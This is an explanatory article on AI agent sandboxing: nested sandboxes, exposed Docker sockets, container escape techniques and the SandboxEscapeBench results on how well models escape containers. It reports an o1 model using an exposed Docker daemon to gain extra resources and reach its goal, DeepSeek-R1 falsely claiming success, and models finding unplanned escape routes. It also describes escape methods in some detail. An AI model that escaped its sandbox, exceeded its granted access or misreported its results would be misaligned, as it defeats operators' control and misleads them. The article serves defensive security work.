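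Claude Code has a setting for this case called enableWeakerNestedSandbox. With it on, the inner sandbox reuses the container's existing /proc, so a sandboxed command can see information about other processes in the container. That may include their command-line arguments, which occasionally contain a password. Anthropic warns that the setting "considerably weakens security" and recommends it only if the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation also offered the setting for Linux hosts that disable unprivileged user namespaces, but such a host may have no outer container to provide that isolation.

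The other solution is to remove the masks from the outer container. Kubernetes' *KEP-4265*, a design proposal, adds an option for this so that users can nest unprivileged containers. A container running as the host's root user could use an unmasked /proc to write to the host's kernel settings, so Kubernetes classes the option as privileged and allows it only for containers with their own user namespace. According to the proposal, the Linux kernel's developers rejected a neater solution that would have let Linux mount a new /proc with masks already in place.

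Kubernetes can now run one cluster inside another without full privileged mode by combining user namespaces for the outer containers with rootless versions of its own components. This improves on Docker-in-Docker, but it relies more heavily on the kernel to confine processes that are root only inside their namespace.

Apple's Seatbelt has a stricter limit. According to *Sandboxing on macOS*, a process already in a Seatbelt sandbox can't apply another policy to itself, and the processes it starts can inherit the existing one. A reply on Apple's developer forum, *Restricting child process sandbox*, also rules out launching a child process with a different profile from its parent. In *sandbox_apply_container*, users of the package manager Homebrew discuss builds that fail because Homebrew runs them in a Seatbelt sandbox and Apple's Swift tools try to start another.

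A coding agent on a Mac can run into the same conflict when a build tool, or a browser with its own sandbox, expects to use Seatbelt. Someone then has to turn off the inner sandbox or run the tool outside the agent's sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime and Claude Code's built-in sandbox also both depend on Seatbelt, so a user can't wrap Claude Code in the runtime and still have the built-in sandbox apply a separate policy to each command. On a Mac, the outer layer of a nested sandbox needs to be a virtual machine.

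A virtual machine can run inside another, but the inner hypervisor normally needs special processor features, which it can use only if the outer hypervisor exposes them. Docker's local sandboxes require this support, called nested virtualization, when they run inside a virtual machine. Users of its cloud sandboxes don't have to set it up.

Many providers leave nested virtualization off. Modal, which rents out cloud sandboxes, enables it only on request. iximiuz Labs' *Running VMs Inside Playground VMs (Nested Virtualization)* explains that the company's standard Firecracker machines hide the processor's virtualization features, which reduces the attack surface. Customers who need those features can choose a different hypervisor with what the company calls a slightly larger attack surface. An agent that already runs in a rented virtual machine may therefore be unable to use a microVM for its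 tests. gVisor is a practical alternative because it can work without those features.

### When does a second layer help?

Nesting can also be a defence, since code that escapes the inner sandbox still has to get out of the outer one. It helps less if the two layers fail for the same reasons.

Suppose each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

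Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from a cause that breaks both layers at once, such as a flaw in a kernel they share. That cause occurs 1 time in 200. Each layer also fails independently 1 time in 200, so both fail this way together about 1 time in 40,000. The total chance that both fail is 1/200 + 1/40,000, or about 1 in 200. Adding the second layer only halves the risk of having one layer, whereas fully independent layers would cut it a hundredfold. If only a tenth of each layer's failures came from the shared cause, both would still fail about 1 time in 925.

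These rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones for agent sandboxes. Even layers with separate flaws may not fail independently, because a determined attacker or a persistent agent chooses where to probe instead of waiting for a random fault. Still, the calculation shows why the number of layers is a poor measure of security.

Bubblewrap inside an ordinary container shares the host's kernel with that container, so a single kernel flaw could defeat both. The inner layer can still help against other failures, such as a careless mount in the outer container. Rootless Kubernetes, which uses a user namespace, offers similarly partial protection. The project lists several past bugs in container software whose damage a user namespace would have limited to an ordinary account. In one from 2026, a maliciously labelled image could make the container program containerd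 run commands on the host. The project also says that user namespaces do not help against flaws in the kernel itself.

A container inside a virtual machine is a better combination, because the two layers do not depend on the same kernel. SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether AI models can break out of containers, uses this design so that a model that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine. Separate kernels do not help if both layers mount the same project folder or allow traffic to the same website, because the agent can use that route without breaking out of either layer.

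The agent must also be unable to switch a layer off. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent controls the private daemon and can give any inner container any privileges. Only the microVM protects the host from the agent, though the test containers may protect the agent's environment from a faulty database.

When one layer has to be weakened, it is usually better to weaken the inner one. Suppose the inner sandbox and the outer container each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent. If Claude Code's weaker nested mode raised the inner sandbox's chance of failure to 1 in 10, both layers would still fail together only 1 time in 1,000. Running the outer container in privileged mode would keep the inner sandbox at full strength, but if a capable attacker could almost always escape that container, the combined chance of failure would be about 1 in 100, no better than the inner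 sandbox alone.

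## Why does an exposed host socket undo a sandbox?

Suppose the agent starts its test database through the developer's own Docker daemon, using the host socket. The agent can now change files far outside its workspace, even though the sandbox's file rules still apply to every command it runs. The kernel enforces those rules only on the agent's process and the programs it starts, but the daemon runs outside the sandbox. When the daemon mounts a folder at the agent's request, the kernel checks the daemon's permissions rather than the agent's.

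### The confused deputy

The daemon is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to carry out requests from callers who have less. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the output replaced the billing records.

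Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a token that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would have had no token for the billing file to give the compiler.

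The Docker daemon is a simpler case because it doesn't act on the requester's authority. The socket's file permissions determine which accounts can connect, and by default any account that can connect can use all of the daemon's powers. A coding agent on a laptop usually runs under the developer's account, so those permissions don't distinguish the sandboxed agent from the developer.

### What the Docker socket gives access to

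Docker warns that only trusted users should control the daemon, because it can give a container unrestricted access to the host's entire disk. This is a normal feature, so an agent that can reach the socket can use it without exploiting a software flaw. On a Linux machine where the daemon runs as root, the agent could read every user's files, alter system programs or start a container without the sandbox's network limits.

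On a Mac or Windows computer, Docker Desktop runs the daemon inside a Linux virtual machine, so control of the daemon gives control of that virtual machine. The virtual machine doesn't fully isolate the user's computer, because Docker Desktop shares folders from the computer with it so that containers can use them. Lisichkin (2026) reports in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* that a privileged container on a Mac could use this sharing to read and write the user's entire home directory.

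Mounting the socket file read-only doesn't stop a process from sending requests to the daemon. It stops the process from deleting or replacing the file, but requests don't change the file, which only serves as an address. The kernel carries them directly from one process to the other, so a request to create a privileged container goes through as easily as a request to list images. macOS makes a similar distinction. Lisichkin notes that it treats connecting to a Unix socket as a network operation.

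Leaving the socket out of the sandbox's directory tree keeps the agent from reaching the daemon, as long as there is no other route to it. On Linux, removing the agent's write permission on the socket also works, and this permission is separate from the mount options. But if the agent shares the developer's account, removing it locks the developer out too.

### The same interface over a network

Hiding the socket file doesn't help if the daemon also accepts requests over a network. Docker listened on a local network port until version 0.5.2, when it switched to a Unix socket, partly because a malicious web page could make a visitor's browser send requests to that port. Users can still turn on network access, and Docker warns that containers may then be able to reach the daemon even when a firewall blocks other machines.

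OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes a model finding such an interface. OpenAI was testing a version of o1-preview, before its final safety training, on a hacking exercise that required it to break into a program in another container and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. A bug stopped that container from starting. The model looked for it on the test network and instead found the Docker daemon of the virtual machine that hosted the test, which a configuration mistake had left open. It used the daemon to find the broken container and briefly tried, but failed, to repair it. It then had the daemon start a new copy that printed the flag, which it read from the copy's logs.

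OpenAI called the behavior benign and within the range of normal troubleshooting, but noted that when the model's goal proved impossible, the model gained access to more resources and used them to reach the goal. The incident did not threaten OpenAI's wider systems, because the company relied on neither the container nor the virtual machine for security.

The model was not a strong hacker. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low, and a later version of similar ability solved 43% of the high-school hacking exercises, 7.3% of the professional ones and none at college level. Any good coding model knows enough about Docker to use an exposed daemon, so an open socket is a more pressing problem than a kernel flaw that only a skilled attacker could exploit.

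A flaw in Docker Desktop, recorded as CVE-2025-9074 (GCVE, 2025), later exposed the same interface on many developers' computers. In versions from 4.25 up to but not including 4.44.3, any Linux container could send commands to the daemon over Docker's internal network without a password or a mounted socket. The container could then control other containers and create new ones. On some Windows installations, it could also mount the computer's drive with the permissions of the user running Docker Desktop. Docker rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

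The interface was reachable even if the user had left Docker's option for network access off, and even with Enhanced Container Isolation, a Docker Desktop feature that normally prevents containers from mounting the socket. An agent in a container with no socket and no extra privileges could still have controlled the daemon. Docker Desktop 4.44.3 fixes the flaw. The evidence that anyone used it in an attack is weak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only a proof of concept in August 2025, while a threat-intelligence feed cited by GCVE reported successful exploitation that December, with 70% confidence.

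### One weakness, three answers

In July 2026, Pillar Security published a sandbox escape, found by Lisichkin, that worked in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI on Macs with Docker Desktop. These tools' default-deny profiles blocked the route Lisichkin had used earlier to escape Antigravity's default-allow sandbox. But with network access turned on, all three tools let the agent run Docker's command-line program and connect to the daemon. The agent could then have Docker start a privileged container and use Docker Desktop's file sharing to change files in the user's home directory. The agent's own process wrote only where the sandbox allowed, so no rule blocked the escape.

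This required plausible settings. In Cursor, the user had to leave the default sandboxed mode on and turn on network access for automatic commands. In Codex, the user had to turn on network access and select the mode that can write to the workspace. Gemini CLI's standard macOS profile already leaves the network open, so its users may not have needed to change a network setting.

Cursor accepted the report, rated the flaw high severity and fixed it. Lisichkin identifies the company's advisory as GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc. The matching public record appears to be the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), which describes the same route to the home directory and lists version 3.0.0 as the fix. It gives a severity score of 7.7 and confirms that the agent could run commands on the Mac with the user's privileges and without another permission prompt.

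The two accounts differ on the conditions, however. Only NVD specifies that the user must have installed the Dev Containers CLI, a tool for setting up development containers, and only Lisichkin mentions the network setting. Anyone still using an older version should update rather than rely on either condition for protection.

The Gemini CLI team replied that this was not a bug, because its documentation already explained the risks. The team can fairly say it didn't hide them, but the agent can still reach the daemon, and users who haven't read the warning are the most likely to be harmed.

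OpenAI agreed that Codex was not supposed to behave this way and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It considered the problem dependent on the user's configuration. It argued that in the current permissions system, a network proxy controls access to Unix sockets and blocks every socket that the active profile does not explicitly allow.

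OpenAI is right that Codex was not exposed by default, since its commands have no network access until the user turns it on. Requiring explicit permission for each socket is also a good rule, but Lisichkin's test seems to have bypassed it. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex has newer permission profiles, which are in beta, and older sandbox settings, and a session can use only one of the two. The socket rules belong to the profiles. Lisichkin started Codex with an option that selects the older settings, under which turning on the network was enough to reach Docker.

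Even in a profile, turning on network access does not by itself start the proxy that OpenAI says controls sockets. OpenAI does not say whether sockets remain blocked while the proxy is off.

A developer who turns on network access so that an agent can download packages has not knowingly given it control of Docker, so Cursor's classification seems more appropriate than OpenAI's. A CVE would also have prompted companies that track CVEs to check how their employees run Codex.

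*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), Pillar's overview of the research, names all three products beside the Docker issue and marks it fixed, but the only advisory it cites is Cursor's. Pillar sells software that monitors agents, so it has an interest in making such findings look serious. Still, Cursor's fix and OpenAI's payment are good evidence that the escape was real. It is less clear how often the escape would happen in practice, because in the demonstrations the user told the agent what to do. Lisichkin argues that instructions hidden in a project's documentation would also work, but gives no success rate, and current models resist many such attacks.

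### Other services within reach

Docker is one of many local services that could give an agent more access than its sandbox allows. Cohen and colleagues also list package managers, build daemons, phone emulators, language servers (which analyse code for an editor) and local databases. A sandbox's transitive reach is everything it can affect through the services it may contact, which can include much more than the services themselves.

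Docker Sandboxes, for example, forwards the SSH agent by default. A process that can reach the SSH agent's socket can sign in to other machines even if the developer's key files are hidden.

Blocking Docker's socket may also leave a second one open. iximiuz Labs' *Docker security introduction* explains that Docker runs alongside another daemon, containerd, which helps it run containers. Linux normally lets only root connect to containerd's socket, but that offers little protection if someone has mounted the socket into a container where the agent is root.

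Desktop sessions have services that open applications for other programs. On a Mac, Launch Services does this, and the applications it opens do not inherit the agent's sandbox, so Cursor's profile restricts access to it. On Linux desktops, some of the services connected to the D-Bus messaging system can also start programs.

Code editors and agents also open local connection points. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61613* (2026) describes one in Cursor's cloud agents that required no authentication. When an agent with a browser visited a malicious page, the page could use this connection point to run code in the agent's sandbox and access the session's files and credentials, including GitHub access tokens. This gave the attacker control of the sandbox's contents but not the host. Cursor fixed the problem on March 31, 2026 by requiring authentication.

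A database can be a confused deputy too. Alderson describes an agent in a locked-down container that is allowed to contact only a staging database. If the agent's database account has administrator rights, which Alderson often sees on staging systems, the agent can make the database server run programs and open network connections. The container's network rules don't apply to those connections because they come from the database server.

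### Which remedies work?

If an agent doesn't need Docker, the best protection is to block Unix sockets. On Linux, Claude Code's optional seccomp filter does this. The sandbox must also block network routes to local services, since a filter on Unix sockets would not have stopped the o1 model or an exploit of CVE-2025-9074.

Blocking sockets is less effective when the project depends on Docker, because the developer has to make an exception. Anthropic, for instance, advises Claude Code users to run Docker commands outside the sandbox. The usual permission checks still apply, but an approved command reaches the same powerful daemon, and the person approving it has to notice any dangerous option in what may be a long command.

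Another approach is to allow only named sockets, as Codex's permission profiles do. This works well for a service with limited powers, but it restricts only which services the agent can contact, not what it can ask them to do. OpenAI describes socket access as an escape hatch for tools such as Docker and advises using it sparingly. The profiles also include a setting that allows every socket, which removes this protection.

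A filter between the agent and the daemon could inspect each request and reject the dangerous ones. This is difficult because starting a harmless test database and starting a container with the host's disk mounted are the same type of request with different parameters. The filter has to account for every parameter that can add a folder, a device or a privilege, including new ones that Docker adds. Docker advises taking particular care to check parameters when a program creates containers for other people.

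Docker's Enhanced Container Isolation blocks socket mounts, but Vulners' *CVE-2026-6406* describes an option in Docker's command-line program that bypassed the block. Hardy ran into a similar problem at Tymshare, where the rules for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and every new permission created security problems in programs that had been safe.

A filter that allows only requests for information is much easier to get right, but it can't start the test database. It can also leak secrets, since the o1 model got its flag by reading a container's logs. If an agent needs only a database, the developer can start the database in advance and give the agent a connection to it alone, using an account without administrator rights. This is close to Hardy's solution, because the connection both identifies the database and gives the agent permission to use it.

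An agent that has to build and run its own containers needs a daemon that can't reach anything valuable. The private daemon in a microVM, described above, is one example. Alderson also recommends disposable virtual machines and reports that restoring one from a saved state takes seconds on a fast computer.

A virtual machine helps only if it shares little with the real computer. Docker Desktop already ran its daemon in a virtual machine, but the Pillar escape succeeded because the home directory was still accessible. A rootless daemon has a similar weakness if it runs under the developer's account, because it can still read the SSH keys and change the startup files that the sandbox was supposed to protect. Running it under a separate account with no personal files would be much safer.

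Lisichkin suggests gVisor, containers and human review as longer-term solutions. The first two would help by keeping the agent away from the host's Docker daemon. Neither would help much if someone passed the Docker socket through to the agent, because the daemon would still carry out the agent's requests on the host.

Even with a private Docker daemon, a virtual machine depends on software that acts for it on the host. Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines, shares files with them through a daemon on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* describes a flaw, fixed in version 3.31.0, in how this file-sharing daemon handled requests. Root inside the virtual machine could make the daemon create links outside the shared folder, then use them to run code as root on the host. An agent with its own Docker daemon can usually become root inside its virtual machine, so any file-sharing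 service on the host has to treat every request from inside as potentially hostile.

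## How do containers get escaped, and how well can AI models do it?

An agent with access to the Docker socket can escape its container without exploiting a software flaw. Exposing the socket is one of several configuration mistakes that make escape possible. Other escapes exploit a flaw in the software that sets up containers or in the kernel they share with the host. Defenders have to deal with each kind separately, because software updates don't fix unsafe settings, and an attack on the kernel may succeed even when the container is configured correctly.

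### Configuration mistakes

Docker's default settings withhold most of root's capabilities from a container and hide the host's folders from it. A misconfiguration restores some of this access, and privileged mode restores nearly all of it. A writable mount of the host's /etc, the folder that holds its settings, can do as much damage as privileged mode. The host runs scheduled jobs as root from lists in that folder, so a container that can edit those lists can choose what the host runs.

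A single extra capability can be enough to escape a container. CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a process read files regardless of their permissions, which a backup program might need. It also lets the process open a file by its identifier on the disk instead of by its path. A container hides the host's files by leaving their paths out of its directory tree, but the files are often on the same disk, so a process with this capability can still read them. Docker stopped granting it by default in 2014, though users can still add it. Another capability lets a process load code into the kernel, which the container shares with the host.

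Developers sometimes make the host's processes visible inside a container for easier debugging. If the container also has the capability that debuggers use, it can inspect and alter programs running on the host. In Kubernetes, the mistake may be giving a container's account permission to create other containers, which lets the container request a privileged one.

The software works as intended in all these cases, so there is nothing to patch. The remedy is to start a container with no capabilities and add back only the ones it needs. It should also have no mounts beyond the workspace, no view of the host's processes, and no socket or account through which it could start other containers.

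### Flaws in container software

A program such as runc has to work both on the host and inside the container. It starts on the host with the host's privileges, sets up the namespaces and mounts, and then hands over to the container's program. Many of runc's flaws come from the short period when code in the container can already influence it but it still has the host's privileges.

The 2024 bug that left a host directory open to code in the container is one example of a flaw that allows escape. A 2019 flaw let a malicious container overwrite the runc program on the host. The next time anyone used runc, the host ran the attacker's code as root.

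In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three more flaws, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. runc masks sensitive files in /proc by mounting harmless ones over them. A container that replaced one of the files involved with a link at the right moment could make runc mount or write to the wrong place, including the host's kernel settings. An attacker needs some control over how a container starts, which an agent has if it can build and run its own images. The maintainers fixed all three flaws in versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3.

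The main remedy is to update the container software promptly. A user namespace also limits the damage from many of these bugs.

### Flaws in the shared kernel

The kernel enforces every namespace and permission, so code that corrupts the kernel can get around all of them. Several well-known flaws involve the way Linux shares memory. The kernel keeps one copy of a file's contents in memory for every process that reads the file. Before a process changes its own view of the contents, the kernel makes a private copy, a technique called copy-on-write. If a bug sends the change to the shared copy instead, the process can alter a file it is only allowed to read. Dirty COW, a flaw from 2016, worked this way, and Dirty Pipe, from 2022, had much the same effect through a different bug. An attacker inside a container could use either flaw to alter code that the host later runs as root.

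Kernel updates close known flaws. Seccomp filters and tight limits on capabilities also help, because many flaws are in parts of the kernel that a typical container never needs. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which the kernel's security mechanisms, including capabilities and seccomp, blocked about 68% of attempts to gain higher privileges, while namespaces and resource limits alone blocked about 22%. Almost a third of the attempts still got through, and no update exists for a flaw that nobody has reported. A second kernel, in gVisor or a virtual machine, gives more protection in both cases.

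### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can escape containers. Each task puts a model in a container with a command line and asks it to read a hidden text, or flag, from a file on the host, which is itself a virtual machine.

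The model is told that it is in a container and should escape, but not which weakness the designers planted. In most tasks it has root access inside the container. It has an internet connection but no search tool, and nobody monitors it or tries to stop it. Every task has a known solution, which the researchers checked by running it.

Of the 18 tasks, four concern orchestration software such as Kubernetes, which manages containers across machines. Eight concern the runtime that starts and runs containers, and six concern the host and its kernel. A security expert rated each task by how long an experienced professional would need, from 1 (under ten minutes) to 5 (one to two hours). Two other experts later rated the tasks independently. Each pair of experts gave the same rating to only 9 to 11 tasks, but their ratings never differed by more than two levels.

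Each model got five runs at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads or writes) per run. Many runs cost about $1. Five runs give only a rough measure of a model's success rate on a task. By the paper's 95% confidence intervals, a model that succeeds in all five could have a true success rate as low as 57%, and one that fails all five could have a rate as high as 43%.

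### Results before and after the update

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, covered nine models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2 and in about 40% of runs at level 3. No model solved any task at levels 4 or 5, which is why AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, published the same month, reported that none had solved the hardest tasks.

Press coverage from that time is now out of date, and some of it was wrong when published. GPT-5 had escaped through Dirty Pipe, a kernel vulnerability, in all five runs and Opus 4.5 in four, but Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that models had not solved the kernel exploits.

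Marchand and colleagues have since updated the paper with results for newer models. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 9 of 18 |
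| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% | 10 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% | 18 of 18 |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs, which the researchers attribute to crashes. A crash is better for the defender than an escape, and someone may notice it, but the attacker gets another try if the machine restarts automatically.

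Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4, so the human ratings do not seem to capture what is difficult for models. The two level 4 tasks depend on how Kubernetes connects the container to services and programs on the host. The level 5 tasks include two old kernel flaws with published exploits. A person needs a long time to understand and adapt such an exploit, but a model may have learned it well in training. This explanation is a guess, since there were only ten runs at level 4.

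The benchmark's layers don't correspond exactly to the causes described above, because most of the runtime tasks are configuration mistakes. Grouped by cause, the 18 tasks are eight configuration mistakes, five flaws in container software and five kernel flaws. Opus 4.5 exploited the configuration mistakes in every run that counted, the kernel flaws in 24% and the flaws in container software in none. In the same order, Mythos Preview's rates were 98%, 84% and 64%, and GPT-5.5's were 90%, 64% and 24%. Flaws in container software may be harder to exploit because the attacker often has to wait for a program on the host to act, or cause it to. In the 2019 runc task, for example, nothing happens until the host uses runc again.

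It is fairly clear that a container with a common configuration mistake offers almost no protection against a capable model that tries to escape. Even Haiku 4.5, a small model, escaped every time from a privileged container and from one with an exposed Docker socket.

### Ability and willingness

A model can score low because it refuses a task or stops early, even if it has the skill to succeed. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Their analysis of the transcripts suggests that refusals and early stopping may also have lowered its score. In 92% of the failures they examined, GPT-5.2 stopped working before it ran out of tokens, and it refused three of the 18 tasks in its first few messages. The Claude models never stopped early. Someone who persuaded GPT-5.2 to continue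 might therefore get a higher score.

DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 70% of the failed runs that the researchers analysed, and it submitted 55 wrong flags in one run. The benchmark counts a run as a success only if the model submits the correct flag, so these false claims don't count as successes in the results.

The prompt also makes escape more likely than in ordinary use, because it describes the exercise as authorised security work and includes an instruction to find a way out. The results show what models can do when they try to escape, but they are weak evidence of how often a coding agent would try unprompted.

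### Hints and longer attempts

The researchers repeated the tasks with a hint that named the type of weakness or the specific flaw. Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks doubled, and it needed far fewer tokens, but GPT-5 improved very little overall. When limited to fewer than 100,000 tokens, however, both models did much better with the hint, which suggests that finding the weakness takes up much of the early effort. The researchers speculate that GPT-5 learns things it can use later when it explores the container without help, and that a hint narrows its search too soon.

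A public security advisory gives an attacker much the same information as the hint. So Opus 4.5's improvement is a reason to install updates soon after an advisory appears, even if a model previously failed to find the flaw on its own.

Larger token budgets also raised success rates. Across all the tasks, each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI reports large gains from bigger budgets in its other cybersecurity tests too. Individual tasks can depart from this trend. Successful runs on the CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH task all used similar numbers of tokens, so an attempt probably has to reach a certain length before it can succeed. On the task with a shared view of the host's processes, successful attempts ranged from short to long, so many short attempts may be a better use of the same budget.

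A test with a small budget can therefore make a sandbox look safer than it is. The benchmark's agent was also quite simple, with no web search or long-term memory, so a better harness might raise the scores.

### What repeated attempts add

At about $1 per run, an attacker can afford to try many times. If a model escapes with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one escape in n runs is

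1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Mythos Preview solved one of the level 4 tasks in one run out of five. If its true success rate on that task is 20%, it has a 67% chance of at least one escape in five runs, 89% in ten and 99% in twenty. But the confidence interval for a single success in five runs is 4% to 62%, so the chance of at least one escape in ten runs could be from about 34% to nearly 100%.

The same formula shows why operators of many agents should care about rare escapes. If an agent had a one in a thousand chance of escaping during a session (an invented figure), a company that ran a thousand sessions would have a 63% chance of at least one escape.

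The formula works for one task with a steady success rate but gives the wrong answer for an average over different tasks, and the paper's two overall figures for Opus 4.5 show why.

The first figure, 49%, is the share of all runs that succeeded in the March version (44 of 90). The updated results include fewer runs, of which 52% succeeded. The paper describes the second figure, 56%, as a share of "samples", meaning runs, but it does not match the share of successful runs in either version. It matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once in the updated results (10 of 18).

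Putting 49% into the formula gives a 97% chance of success in five runs, so Opus 4.5 should have solved 17 or 18 tasks. It solved ten. The 49% is an average across tasks, and Opus 4.5 succeeded at eight of them every time and failed at another eight every time. Repeated attempts don't help on tasks it always solves or can't solve, so they made a difference only on the remaining two, which it solved in four runs and two runs out of five.

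The correct method is to apply the formula to each task separately and average the results. This gives a lower figure than applying the formula to the average success rate, unless every task has the same success rate or there is only one attempt.

Whether an agent can escape a real sandbox depends mainly on the sandbox's weaknesses. An agent in a privileged container will probably get out on the first try, but if a container has no weakness the agent can use, even a hundred tries may fail. Zero successes in five runs is still poor evidence that a model could never succeed.

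### Four routes the designers missed

While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues discovered that models had found four ways to the flag that nobody had planned.

Two of them bypassed the container's boundary by using an internal network that connected the container to its host. The researchers had created their virtual machines with Vagrant, a tool that gives each one a publicly known default username, password and login key. One model guessed the default password and logged in. Another recalled that the default key existed and where to download it. The researchers turned off password logins and had Vagrant replace the key on each machine. Blocking the container's network route to the host would have stopped both.

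In the other two cases, the model escaped through the kernel but used a different flaw from the one under test. One task was built around a difficult networking flaw, but the model used an easier flaw in eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. The researchers then removed eBPF from that kernel. In the other task, Opus 4.5 was supposed to exploit an eBPF flaw and had a prepared exploit for it. It checked the kernel version, realised that Dirty COW would also work and used that instead. The researchers then removed a capability that the Dirty COW route needed.

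The benchmark's designers knew container escapes well and tried to leave exactly one way out of each container. An ordinary development team is likely to leave more. Old kernels are a particular problem because they accumulate known flaws, so fixing the most recently publicized one may leave several others open.

### How Claude Cowork's agent reached a Mac's files

Virtual machines protect against flaws in a shared kernel, but a finding from July 2026 shows that a shared folder can remove much of that protection. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs inside a Linux virtual machine when used in local mode on a Mac, and the user connects the folders it may work on. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes how researchers at the security company Accomplish AI got from the virtual machine to the rest of the Mac's files,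 using an attack they named SharedRoot.

The virtual machine had a writable mount of the Mac's entire file system, but only root inside the virtual machine could use it, and the agent ran as an ordinary user. The researchers got past this restriction with CVE-2026-46331, a copy-on-write flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that manages network traffic. Like Dirty COW, it let an ordinary process alter file contents in shared memory. According to the security company SOCRadar, a privileged helper program then ran the altered data, which reportedly made the agent root.

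Once the agent was root, it could use the mount to read and change any file that the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. The attack did not need a flaw in the hypervisor or macOS, because the Mac's file-sharing service accepted requests from root inside the virtual machine, as it was supposed to. Only the separation between ordinary users and root in Linux had kept the agent from the user's files, and a single kernel flaw was enough to bypass it.

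Docker Sandboxes also lets an agent become root inside its microVM, but by default it shares only the workspace, so becoming root doesn't give the agent access to the developer's other files. Cowork likewise needed the Mac to share only the folders the user had connected. A kernel update fixes this flaw, but as long as the mount remained, the next flaw that lets an ordinary user become root would expose the user's other files again.

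Accomplish AI disclosed the attack on July 23 and estimated that it had exposed about 500,000 Mac users. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix. The next version of Cowork runs the agent in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for most users. The Next Web reports that those who choose the local mode remain exposed unless they restrict file sharing and take other precautions.

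Anthropic's response reduced the number of people at risk, but it seems inadequate for a product that asks users to choose which folders to connect. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description, from May, of its aim to "set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach". Cowork's local mode fell short of that aim because a bug in Linux could expose folders the user had not connected, and users had no reason to expect this.

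No real attacks are confirmed to have used SharedRoot. The researchers demonstrated it on their own Mac, and it depended on a vulnerable kernel in the virtual machine. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, calls the kernel flaw a zero-day, but also reports that Linux developers fixed it in mid-June, more than a month before the disclosure. The fix protects a virtual machine only after someone updates the kernel inside it, which updating macOS doesn't do.

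Anthropic had a stronger case for rejecting an earlier report about Cowork on Windows. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes an attack that ran commands as root inside Cowork's sandbox and removed its network restrictions. Anthropic replied that the attacker would already have to be running code on the user's computer. Such an attacker starts outside the sandbox and usually has access to the user's files already, whereas SharedRoot started with the agent inside the sandbox.

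### Can models find new flaws?

Every successful escape in SandboxEscapeBench used a known flaw or a known type of mistake. In March, Marchand and colleagues concluded that up-to-date, correctly configured container runtimes were still adequate for the models of the time, but they also advised developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Both positions can be right if most containers are not perfectly configured and updated. However, the evidence for the first was limited even then, because every task contained a known weakness and the models had little reason to look for a new one.

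Earlier research had shown that AI systems could find previously unknown vulnerabilities. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an agent discovered one in SQLite, a widely used database program. They also cite CyberGym, a 2025 test built on 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, in which models discovered 35 new ones. Models' general cybersecurity skills were improving too. AISI found that their success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 10% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. In 2025, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that would require a person to have more than ten years of experience.

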